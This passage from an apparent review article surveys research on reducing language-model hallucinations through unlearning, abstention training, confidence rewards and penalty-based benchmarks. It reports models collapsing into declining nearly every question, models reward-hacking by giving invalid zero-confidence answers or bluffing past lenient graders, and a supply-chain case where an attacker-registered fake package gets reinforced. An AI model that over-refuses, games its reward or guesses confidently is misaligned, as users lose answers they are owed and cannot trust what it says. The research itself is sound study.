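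Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, used unlearning against these names in two open models that write code. They began with 20 programming tasks on which the original model had named at least one real and at least one invented package. The model wrote code for each task and listed the packages it needed. A program then looked up every name in a fixed copy of PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and divided the tokens of the reply into three groups, each with its own loss:

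L = 1.00 × L_CE(real names) + 1.25 × L_NPO(invented names) + 1.00 × L_CE(all other text)

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss. The first term makes real names more likely, the second suppresses invented ones, and the third keeps the surrounding text stable. When Spracklen and colleagues left out the third term, the models became much worse at coding and sometimes kept generating text indefinitely.

The model trained on the same labelled replies several times before it wrote new ones. Once a task produced no more invented names, or after five such rounds, the model reworded the task and continued. Nobody had to list the invented names in advance. Training on each batch of replies 14 times left 4.0 percent of the names invented, compared with 13.8 percent after one pass. Six rounds of rewording brought the rate to 3.9 percent, compared with 10.7 or 12.7 percent without rewording (Spracklen and colleagues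 give both figures).

They compared the full method with simpler ones, measuring coding ability as the average score on four sets of programming problems:

| Method | Invented names, 7B model | Coding score, 7B model | Invented names, 16B model | Coding score, 16B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 67.0 | 27.8% | 77.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.2% | 67.0 | 13.8% | 77.4 |
| NPO | 14.2% | 66.1 | 17.6% | 76.2 |
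| Full method | 2.6% | 68.6 | 6.1% | 73.2 |

The smaller model lost no coding ability on average, but the larger one lost about four points. Gradient ascent, by contrast, halved the larger model's rate of invented names with almost no loss of coding ability.

Any name missing from PyPI counted as invented, including names the model had never produced before, so the drop means most of the displaced probability did not go to new inventions. In one example, the invented names "wsgi" and "asgi" lost nearly all their probability, while the real packages uvicorn and wsgiref became almost certain. But Spracklen and colleagues don't separate the remaining inventions into old and new. They also checked only that a package exists, so a real package that is useless for the task counted as correct. And because the rate is the share of all listed names that are invented, a model could lower it by listing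 more well-known packages.

Each test task was a reworded version of one of the 20 training tasks. The result therefore shows that the suppression persists when a task is reworded, but not that it carries over to unfamiliar programming tasks.

Spracklen and colleagues also tried the terms for real and invented names separately. With either term alone, the smaller model still invented about 12 percent of names, compared with 2.6 percent with both. This fits the idea that suppressing false outputs works better when training also raises the probability of correct ones. However, the combined run used a learning rate five times as high and trained for longer, which may account for part of the difference.

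They call the change surgical because the smaller model's output probabilities shifted about 18 times as much on package questions as on ordinary code. But the shift on general instructions was 0.99, not far below the 1.42 on package questions. They did not test whether the model's answers to other factual questions improved or worsened.

### Why package names suit unlearning

A complete list of valid package names exists, so a program can label millions of replies without human help. An invented name occupies a few separate tokens, so training can suppress it without suppressing the correct code around it. Most importantly, the model has usually learned the name of a real package that would work, so probability can shift from the invented name to the real one.

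These results don't conflict with Kalai and Vempala's theorem, because its regularity assumption doesn't hold here. Names can be checked against PyPI's list to tell real ones from invented ones, and training gives the model some of that information.

Spracklen and colleagues suggest that the method could also work for bibliographic references, programming interfaces and formal proofs, where a program can check the output. They exclude open-ended factual claims. Even for packages, the check fails if the list includes an invented name that an attacker has already registered. The program then labels the name as real, and the training makes the model more likely to recommend it.

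A developer with such a list could instead check each name against it as the model writes. That would catch every name missing from the list, including the 3 to 6 percent that survived unlearning. Spracklen and colleagues agree that unlearning doesn't replace this check. But unlearning still works where no checker is running, and it avoids repeated attempts in which the model replaces one rejected invention with another.

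### Putting a refusal in the gap

When no true answer is available, unlearning should shift probability from the falsehood to an abstention. The direct approach is to train the model to reply "I don't know" to every question in the forget set. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, calls this rejection fine-tuning. It is difficult to keep the refusals from spreading to other questions.

Much of the evidence comes from TOFU, a test in which a model first learns about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports how well a model kept the rest of its knowledge after "I don't know" training with a retain term. The model scored 0.67 after forgetting 1 percent of the authors, 0.00 at 5 percent and 0.06 at 10 percent. Hossain and Kagal report a much smaller loss from a similar method, with a score of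 0.54 at 10 percent, compared with 0.61 for a model that had never learned about those authors. The score is a harmonic mean of several tests, so failing just one can bring it close to zero. This could happen if the model started declining questions about the remaining authors.

In *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) reduce the model's attention to the words that carry a fact instead of using a fixed refusal text. They find these words by masking each one and measuring how much less certain the model's prediction becomes. They then multiply the attention on the important words by 1 − λ and rescale all the attention to sum to one. If a word receives 60 percent of the attention and λ is 0.9, its share drops to 13 percent. They train a small set of added weights to reproduce this pattern on the forget set, while a second term strengthens attention to important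 words in the retain set.

The original model correctly answered Brussels when asked where an invented author was born. After unlearning with a method that directly lowers the probability of the target words, it answered London. After unlearning with Tan and colleagues' method, it answered, "Nobody knows." Accuracy on other invented authors rose from 70 to 76 percent, and accuracy on general knowledge fell from 83 to 80 percent.

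Tan and colleagues report no hallucinations on the original questions and a rate of 5 to 7 percent on reworded or distorted ones. GPT-4 judged the replies and counted only coherent, factually wrong statements as hallucinations. This excluded garbled replies, and at least one of the published examples is garbled. "Nobody knows" is also a poor way to abstain, because it is a claim about the world rather than about the model. In this case the claim is false, since the author's birthplace was in the training data.

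Xu, Zhao and colleagues train the model on deliberately vague replies instead. Asked how fans can contact someone, the model mentions "conventional electronic communication channels" rather than an email address. Trained this way, the model retained 74 percent of the details it was supposed to keep, much more than with gradient ascent or NPO. A vague reply is less likely to be false than a specific one, but the user can't tell from it that the model lacks the answer.

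Standard measures of forgetting can reward new falsehoods. Xu, Zhao and colleagues count a detail as forgotten if the new reply contradicts the old one, so a wrong email address counts as a success. TOFU's main measure compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forgotten authors, and the retrained model may well make up answers about them. Tan and colleagues' method scored 0.17 on this measure, while the method that answered "London" scored 0.89. In Hossain and Kagal's tests, prompts supplying false facts about the authors passed the measure's usual threshold, but prompts supplying evasive replies failed it.

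### False statements as clues to memorised text

Despite its name, Hallucination-Guided Unlearning is mainly a way to find and suppress memorised material. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues suspect that some confident but unsupported statements come from text that a model has memorised too strongly, so they use such statements to locate the parts of the network that store that text.

The method selects prompts where the model is uncertain and a trusted collection of documents offers little evidence. It then flags the words in each reply that the evidence doesn't support and that the model predicts inconsistently over repeated runs. It scores each feed-forward neuron by how active it was on the flagged words and how strongly it affected their probability. It selects the top 1 percent in each layer and trains a gate on each of those neurons, leaving the original weights unchanged. The gate multiplies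 the neuron's activity by a number between 0 and 1. The training makes the flagged words less likely while penalising changes to the model's other predictions.

The method finds targets fairly well. In a pool of TOFU prompts, 5 percent concerned material to be forgotten, compared with 64 percent of the 512 prompts the method selected. The main tests measure how well a model forgets news articles, books, hazardous knowledge or invented authors. Success on these tests doesn't mean fewer false answers, because much of the material to be forgotten is accurate.

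Zhang, Zhong and colleagues report one result on hallucination, a fall in the share of unsupported statements from 27.1 to 11.8 percent. They measured this with a different checking program from the one that guided the training. They don't say how many correct statements the model lost, or what the rate would have been with randomly chosen neurons. They acknowledge that missing knowledge may call for a correction or a search instead.

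Prompts designed to extract the unlearned material still recovered 38 percent of the target behaviour, compared with 54 percent after NPO. This is a serious weakness when the goal is privacy, but it matters less for ordinary falsehoods, since few users work hard to extract a wrong answer.

### Calibration and over-refusal afterwards

In principle, unlearning need not harm answer calibration. Suppose that on each of 100 questions, a calibrated model gives its first choice a probability of 50 percent, its second 40 percent and the rest a combined 10 percent. The first choice is false on 50 questions, and the second is right on 40 of those. If training removes the first choice on exactly those 50 questions and scales up the other probabilities in proportion, the second choice rises to 80 percent there and is right 80 percent of the time.

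The squeezing effect is a reason to doubt that real training works this neatly, but there is little evidence either way. Neither Spracklen and colleagues nor Zhang, Zhong and colleagues measured answer calibration. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports calibration errors but does not test how unlearning affects calibration. It adjusted Qwen3.5-27B's confidence in order to use it to judge what the model knew, and the adjustment lowered the calibration error from 0.144 to 0.062.

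There is slightly more evidence on refusals. After Hallucination-Guided Unlearning, the model refused 3.4 percent of harmless requests, compared with 9.8 percent after NPO with a term to protect other behaviour. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues don't give the rate for the original model, so we can't tell how many of these refusals the unlearning caused. When asked about the forgotten material, the model refused 19.1 percent of the time after Hallucination-Guided Unlearning and 38.4 percent after the NPO variant. After the first method, the model therefore gave some other reply to about four in five of these questions, and the researchers don't report how many of those replies contained new falsehoods.

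## Can a model be trained to decline when it does not know?

Editing and unlearning both require someone to find the model's falsehoods first. Training a model to decline doesn't require a list of falsehoods or the answers the model lacks. It does use questions with known answers, so that a program can check which ones the model gets wrong. But if the model learns to recognise its own guesses, it can also decline questions that nobody has checked, such as a stranger's birthday. This works only if something inside the model is different when it guesses than when it recalls a fact it has learned.

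### Signs of what a model knows

One sign is agreement between repeated answers. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday, for example, suggest that it was guessing. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, turned agreement into a number by asking a model each question ten times and calculating the entropy of its answers:

u = −Σ p_j ln p_j

where p_j is the share of replies that give answer j. Ten identical answers give 0, and ten different ones give 2.3. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, found a related effect in Llama 3.1 8B. When they sampled several replies and kept the most common one, false answers became rarer, while correct answers and abstentions both increased. Agreement can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time.

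The probabilities a model assigns to its answer's tokens can also help indicate whether the answer is right, even when its stated confidence does not. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several supplied passages. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing, while the average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72. The token probabilities ranked the answers fairly well but were far too high as estimates of the chance that each was right, with a calibration error of 0.36. The familiarity features described earlier also indicate what a model knows.

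### Relabelling the questions a model fails

In R-Tuning, the model answers each training question once, and a program compares the reply with the reference answer. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on the reference answers, with "I am sure" added where the model was right and "I am unsure" where it was wrong. In one variant, the expression of uncertainty replaces the answer. Another variant marks the half of the questions with the highest entropy as unsure, so it doesn't need to check the model's replies.

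Zhang, Diao and colleagues scored three models, with 3 to 13 billion weights, by average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are its correct ones. On school and professional subjects absent from the training data, the largest model, LLaMA 13B, scored 77.4 when trained to decline and 67.4 after ordinary fine-tuning. Smaller models gained less, and on new kinds of factual question LLaMA 7B scored lower than with ordinary fine-tuning (74.6 compared with 78.1). The researchers take the higher scores as a sign of better calibration, but the score depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would not change it. They also report accuracy only over the questions the model was willing to answer, which leaves out any it declined but would have answered correctly.

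Wei and colleagues tested a stricter version. They sampled 256 replies to each training question and relabelled it "I don't know" if none was correct. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, without access to documents:

| Fine-tuning | Correct | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Reference answers only | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
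| Reference answers and "I don't know" | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| The model's own reasoning and "I don't know" | 40.4% | 48.1% | 11.5% |

The model trained on reference answers and "I don't know" gave 14.3 points fewer correct answers than the original model, but only 5.0 points fewer false ones. Most of that loss probably comes from the fine-tuning itself, since training on reference answers alone lowered correct answers by 11.2 points. As in the earlier experiments on unfamiliar facts, the training taught the model to give answers it hadn't already learned. Training on the model's own reasoning preserved its correct answers but did not reduce the false ones.

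Training with "I don't know" labels also made the model decline questions it could previously answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model solved 83.0 percent. After the training, it solved 2.4 percent and declined 91.3 percent.

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) gives two explanations for over-refusal of this kind. Two questions may look alike to the model even though one is labelled with an answer and the other with "I don't know". The model may also learn some facts during fine-tuning while the questions about them are still labelled "I don't know".

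Other supervised attempts have had different problems. Search agents, which look for information before answering, still refused only 10 to 13 percent of the time after fine-tuning on examples of refusal, according to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026). *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that models lost many correct answers when they learned to refuse harmful requests before learning to decline questions they could not answer, while the reverse order preserved those answers. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that supervised abstention carries over poorly to new subjects and that further fine-tuning can erode it.

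### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If the model has probability q of being right, answering scores q on average and declining scores 0. Even a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 on average, so to maximize this reward the model should never decline.

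A common training method, GRPO, scores each reply against others to the same question. Reply i has the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

and training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely. If a group contains only false answers and abstentions, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from it. If the group also contains a correct answer, the abstentions score below average. Abstaining is therefore never rewarded and sometimes penalised.

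*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured how reinforcement learning affects a model's responses to unanswerable questions, such as mathematics problems with a necessary number removed. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct declined to answer 30 percent of one set of unanswerable word problems before reinforcement learning and 8 percent afterwards.

They then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The table compares the same model after each kind of training:

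| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems declined | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable factual questions declined | 9% | 99% |
| School mathematics solved (GSM8K) | 90% | 85% |
| Harder mathematics solved (MATH-500) | 72% | 72% |
| Competition problems solved (AMC 2023) | 57% | 50% |

The model had trained only on mathematics, and the 99 percent doesn't show that it could tell answerable from unanswerable questions in other subjects. That test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would score 100 percent. All the answerable tests were in mathematics, so we can't tell how many ordinary factual questions the model would also have declined. A smaller mathematics model, with 1.5 billion weights, hardly learned to decline until unanswerable problems made up 30 percent of the training data.

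A problem with missing information also differs from a question about a birthday the model never saw in training, because other people know the birthday. A model can tell that a number is missing by reading the problem carefully, but nothing in a question about a birthday shows whether the model has learned the date.

Whether a model declines may also depend on the prompt. Shi and colleagues added to every question an instruction to reply "I don't know" when appropriate. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half the training prompts had such an instruction but none of the test prompts did, and the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero.

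### A separate reward for declining

TruthRL gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a false answer. This is the scoring rule for behavioural calibration with a threshold of 0.5, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if q, the probability of being correct, is above one half. In a group of responses to the same question with one abstention and three false answers, the abstention has an advantage of 1.73 and each false answer −0.58, so the model can learn to decline by training on questions it never gets right.

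Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, then tested them on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions. These are the results for Llama without documents, with the three other sets averaged:

| Training | CRAG: correct | False | Declined | Other sets: correct | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | 29.5% | 55.9% | 14.6% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% | 34.7% | 65.3% | 0% |
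| TruthRL | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 28.4% | 21.9% | 49.7% |

On the other sets, the model's false answers fell by more than half and its correct answers fell by only about one percentage point, so declining carried over to new questions. Qwen lost more correct answers, which fell from 22.7 to 18.6 percent averaged over all four sets, while its false answers fell from 61.4 to 12.9 percent.

The comparison with the original model understates the loss of correct answers, because a developer could have used the same training to increase accuracy. Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, TruthRL lowered the rate of correct answers on Llama's other sets by 6.3 points and the rate of false ones by 43.4 points. This trade is worthwhile at any threshold above about 13 percent. On GSM8K, the TruthRL model solved 84.6 percent of the problems and declined only 2.7 percent, so it avoided the over-refusal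 that supervised training had caused.

Wei and colleagues also changed the reward for declining in tests on CRAG with retrieved documents. If declining earns a, answering is the better choice when q is above (1 + a)/2:

| Reward for declining | Threshold for answering | Correct | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

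These figures give a rough test of behavioural calibration. Raising the threshold from 50 to 75 percent reduced correct answers by 6.1 percentage points and false ones by 3.6, so about 63 percent of the withdrawn answers were right. That is within the 50 to 75 percent range expected of a calibrated model. When the threshold rose from 25 to 50 percent, only about 13 percent of the withdrawn answers were right, so the model with the lowest threshold was still answering too many questions it had little chance of getting right. The comparison is approximate because the rows come from separate training runs. Wei and colleagues do not report a measure of calibration error.

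They also tried giving the training program a fixed list of questions that the original model couldn't answer, and rewarding the model for abstaining on them. False answers rose slightly, from 19.4 to 21.9 percent. They attribute this to the list going out of date as the model learned, a problem that also affects supervised labels.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues instead train a model to answer every question and state a confidence c between 0 and 1. If v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

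R = v − (c − v)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have used since 1950. If the answer has a probability q of being right, the average reward is

q − q(1 − c)² − (1 − q)c² = q² − (c − q)²

The model's expected score is highest when its stated confidence, c, equals its true chance of being right, q. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. A model that reports its confidence honestly scores q² on average, which grows with q, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If it guesses an unknown birthday, claiming certainty scores −0.995 on average, while stating a confidence of 1/365 scores slightly more than zero.

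Not every proper scoring rule works here. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer gets a negative reward on average when its chance of being right is below about 65 percent, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets zero. In a toy task where the model had to predict the next of five random outcomes, Damani and colleagues' model learned to give an invalid answer nearly every time, which made it perfectly calibrated but never correct. The version trained with the Brier score was correct 34.4 percent of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version did not resort to invalid answers, though it was slightly less accurate.

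For the main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing some or all of the relevant passages from two-thirds of them. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets covering facts, science, common sense and mathematics. No version declined, so every answer that wasn't correct was false:

| Training | HotpotQA: correct | Calibration error | Six other sets: correct | Calibration error |
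|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With the confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, it lowered calibration error by 0.34 on HotpotQA and by 0.25 on the other datasets, so about three-quarters of the improvement carried over to other subjects. With Qwen3 8B, calibration error on HotpotQA fell less, from 0.36 to 0.23.

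The trained model was less well calibrated on rare facts than its average suggests. On SimpleQA, where it got only 12.1 percent of answers right, its calibration error was 0.34, which is poor but much better than the 0.88 after ordinary reinforcement learning. When asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, the trained model invented a winner and gave a confidence of 25 percent. The ordinary model named a different wrong person with complete confidence. A program that withheld answers with confidence below 50 percent would have blocked only the first answer.

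Damani and colleagues also trained a model that earned half a point for declining, then asked it to answer every question and state its confidence. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, so learning to decline at one threshold did little to calibrate its confidence elsewhere.

Honest confidence, by contrast, is enough for behavioural calibration at every threshold. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, make the connection exact. They rescale the threshold game so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, which still makes answering worthwhile only when q exceeds t. Suppose a program answers whenever the stated confidence c exceeds t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward is

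c(2v − 1) + (c − c²) = 2cv − c²

which is the same as Damani and colleagues' reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves a more general result, in which some thresholds can count more than others.

Wu and colleagues first tried stating a random threshold with each training question. The threshold had little effect, and the model declined too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. Training it to state its confidence worked better. After training on mathematics, their model with four billion weights had a calibration error on SimpleQA similar to those of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models in 2025, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

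### When a model learns to decline everything

A reward for declining can teach a model to decline almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, a reward of 0.05 for refusing led a search agent to refuse 99.9 percent of the time when it trained by reinforcement learning from scratch. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, saw the same result in a small Qwen3 model on mathematics, with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0.4 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. If a model solves only a tenth of the problems at first, its average reward is 0.1 for trying and 0.4 for declining, so it may stop trying before it has learned to solve more.

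Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, showed that a model can stop answering questions it knows. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering dropped from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time. In a control run that removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones.

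Their explanation starts from the probability of answering, σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is the model's tendency to answer. Part of v is common to all questions, so penalties on hard questions also lower it for easy ones. The training signal that could raise it again is proportional to

σ(v) × (1 − σ(v))

When the model answers one time in a thousand, this factor is about 0.001. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but its effect on v is multiplied by the same factor, so it shrinks too. A larger model with seven billion weights recovered after more than 6,000 steps in a single run.

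GRPO can also undo the intended penalty. If only one reply in a group of G gives an answer, its advantage is √(G − 1) if right and −√(G − 1) if wrong, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. A penalty of 4.5 points should train the model to answer only when its chance of being right is above 82 percent, but in such groups the threshold is 50 percent.

TruthRL's threshold was 50 percent anyway, so this distortion did not affect it. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL escaped collapse because answering every question was probably worthwhile on its training data. This explanation fits the runs with retrieved documents better than the runs without them, where both original models scored below zero on CRAG. Some other condition for collapse was probably missing in the runs without documents.

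Arora and colleagues keep abstention in training but change what the training maximises. If p_S is the probability of success, p_E the probability of an error and c the reward for declining, their objective is

(1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E)

The first term falls without limit as success becomes impossible, so the model is still pushed to solve problems even when it declines nearly all of them. Under this objective, a model that is right on a single question with probability q whenever it answers should always answer if q is at least c, and otherwise answer a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − q) of the time. At c = 0.8, it would answer about a fifth of the time even with almost no chance of being right. Actual training uses a limited number of attempts, and when none succeeds, only the second term, which favours declining, has any effect.

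Arora and colleagues trained one Qwen3 4B model with five instructions, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction reduced false answers from 79.1 to 8.9 percent and correct answers by 3.1 percentage points. At most 20.9 percent of answers were correct at first, so the model lost at least one in seven of its correct answers and declined at least 73 percent of the problems. The caution also carried over to AbstentionBench, a collection of unanswerable and underspecified questions from many subjects. The most cautious setting scored 0.677 on a measure that penalises both missed and needless abstentions, compared with 0.590 for the standard Qwen3 4B assistant. Arora and colleagues did not report calibration error or test recall of rare facts.

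Che and colleagues recommend removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and a program withholds answers below a confidence threshold only once the model is in use. They also give correct answers more weight than the Brier score. With the Brier score alone, a model that is right less than half the time can gain by giving more wrong answers and reporting low confidence in them. Damani and colleagues saw this happen when a model trained only on confidence ended with no correct answers.

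On the same mixture of questions, Che and colleagues' method raised the share of questions answered by the small model from 47 to about 80 percent, and its accuracy from 43 to 69 percent. The Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.27 to 0.22. But they used a separate linear classifier to read confidence from the model's activations and did not test confidence stated in words.

No study has yet compared the two remedies fairly, which would require testing both on factual questions like the unknown birthday. Arora and colleagues' model gave more correct answers and fewer false ones than a model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward and a threshold, but the comparison covered only mathematics. Che and colleagues used factual questions but compared their method with the ordinary penalty, not with Arora and colleagues' objective.

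## How do current models trade correct answers against false ones?

Training a model to decline questions usually lowers its scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring is why hallucinations persist after post-training, even though researchers know many ways to reduce them.

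### Why most benchmarks reward guessing

A benchmark that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else favours guessing for the same reason the right-or-wrong training reward does. If one of a finite number of possible answers is right, at least one has a nonzero chance of being right, so giving it scores more on average than declining to answer. Benchmarks influence more than a training reward does, because developers also use them to choose training data and methods and to decide which models to release.

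To find out how common this kind of scoring is, Kalai and colleagues looked at four popular leaderboards in June 2025. Two of them combined several tests and the other two covered one test each, for a total of ten different tests. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues list how each one treats "I don't know":

| What the model does | Tests | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses among given options | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | None |
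| Chooses an option or gives a short answer | BIG-Bench Hard, Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Solves mathematics problems | MATH (hardest level), Omni-MATH | None |
| Follows detailed writing instructions | IFEval | None |
| Repairs real software | SWE-bench | None |
| Replies to real users' requests | WildBench | Partial |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. Its ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains some hallucinations. Several of the tests also use a language model as the grader, and these graders sometimes mark wrong answers as correct, so a bluff can earn full marks.

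The survey shows that the incentive exists, but not how much hallucination it causes. Kalai and colleagues don't document a case in which a developer dropped a remedy because it lowered a score. IFEval and SWE-bench are also weak examples, because neither mainly tests whether a model can recall facts. Still, developers advertise accuracy on factual tests, as Google did for Gemini 3 with SimpleQA, although SimpleQA's creators didn't intend this use.

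### Putting the penalty in the question

The scoring rule for behavioural calibration discourages guessing by deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering is worthwhile only when confidence exceeds t. When t is 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. The preprint gives 2 in one place, which is a misprint, since a penalty of 2 would set the threshold at two-thirds. Giving 1 point for a right answer, t for declining and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentive without negative scores.

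Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and Kalai and colleagues cite a 1970 paper on it. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its tests, uses a "net score" that deducts one point per error. Kalai and colleagues add the idea of stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. An invented weight limit for a lift does more harm than an invented meaning for an acronym, and a model can't adjust to how severely a test treats errors unless the penalty is stated. If the penalty is hidden, the scoring rule determines whether a model that guesses often scores higher than one that often declines to answer. Stating the penalty means a single model can do best under every rule, by guessing or declining as instructed.

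They want the creators of popular benchmarks to adopt this rule, because separate hallucination tests get less attention from developers.

### Declining when two answers disagree

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy in February 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. A model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the program returned the first answer. Otherwise, it returned "I don't know". The table shows the results when the questions did not mention a penalty. The shares of false and declined answers follow from the scores Kalai and colleagues published with and without a one-point penalty.

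| Model | Correct | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The remedy removed about two-thirds of the false answers in the first three models and a third in Claude, which already declined to answer far more often than the others. It also lowered accuracy in all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. About 34 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's withheld answers had been right, as had about 19 percent of GPT-5's. The remedy raises each model's score at thresholds above that model's percentage.

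Most of the remaining false answers are ones the model gave twice. The method costs more than twice as much as a single answer.

### What changes when the model knows the penalty

Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring rule to every question. The next table gives each model's score per 100 questions, with one point deducted for each wrong answer:

| Model | No change | Penalty stated | Remedy only | Both |
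|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Stating the penalty helped every model without further training. For Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, however, comparing two answers helped more than stating the penalty, which suggests that these models do not fully use the information about their uncertainty that repeated answers can provide.

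Kalai and colleagues report that the remedy improved scores at every stated penalty, but the remedy they used at a penalty of zero was different. There they instructed the model always to make its best guess, so the program chose the better of the two answers instead of declining, which raised accuracy by one or two points. The results show that a developer can use a second answer to improve scores under any stated rule, but they don't show that declining improves accuracy.

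Higher penalties showed that the models were overconfident. With three or nine points deducted for each error, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score with a three-point penalty means that fewer than 75 percent of the answers a model gave were right. In the *Nature* version's supplementary figures, Kalai and colleagues show that models declined more often as the threshold rose, with one exception. The models therefore adjusted in the right direction, but not enough to be behaviourally calibrated.

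Stated rules can also show how many correct answers a cautious model is holding back. Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA, first with no scoring rule and then with an instruction to make their best guess:

| Model and instruction | Correct | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
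| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without a rule, o4-mini looks more accurate, as it did in OpenAI's figures. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly ahead, so it scored lower in the first test because it declined more questions, not because it knew less. When it guessed on nearly everything it had declined, GPT-5-mini gained 5.8 points of correct answers and 55.9 points of false ones, so only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right. On these questions, it had rarely declined when it would have answered correctly, although its false-answer rate of 20.8 percent means it was still guessing too often.

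Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. For example, someone who asks what an acronym stands for doesn't add that a wrong answer loses three points. An open rubric therefore tests whether a model can adjust its caution, but most users will get the developer's default level of caution. Measuring that default still requires tests that don't state a scoring rule.

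### A leaderboard that penalises errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this kind from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to a threshold of 50 percent. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero.

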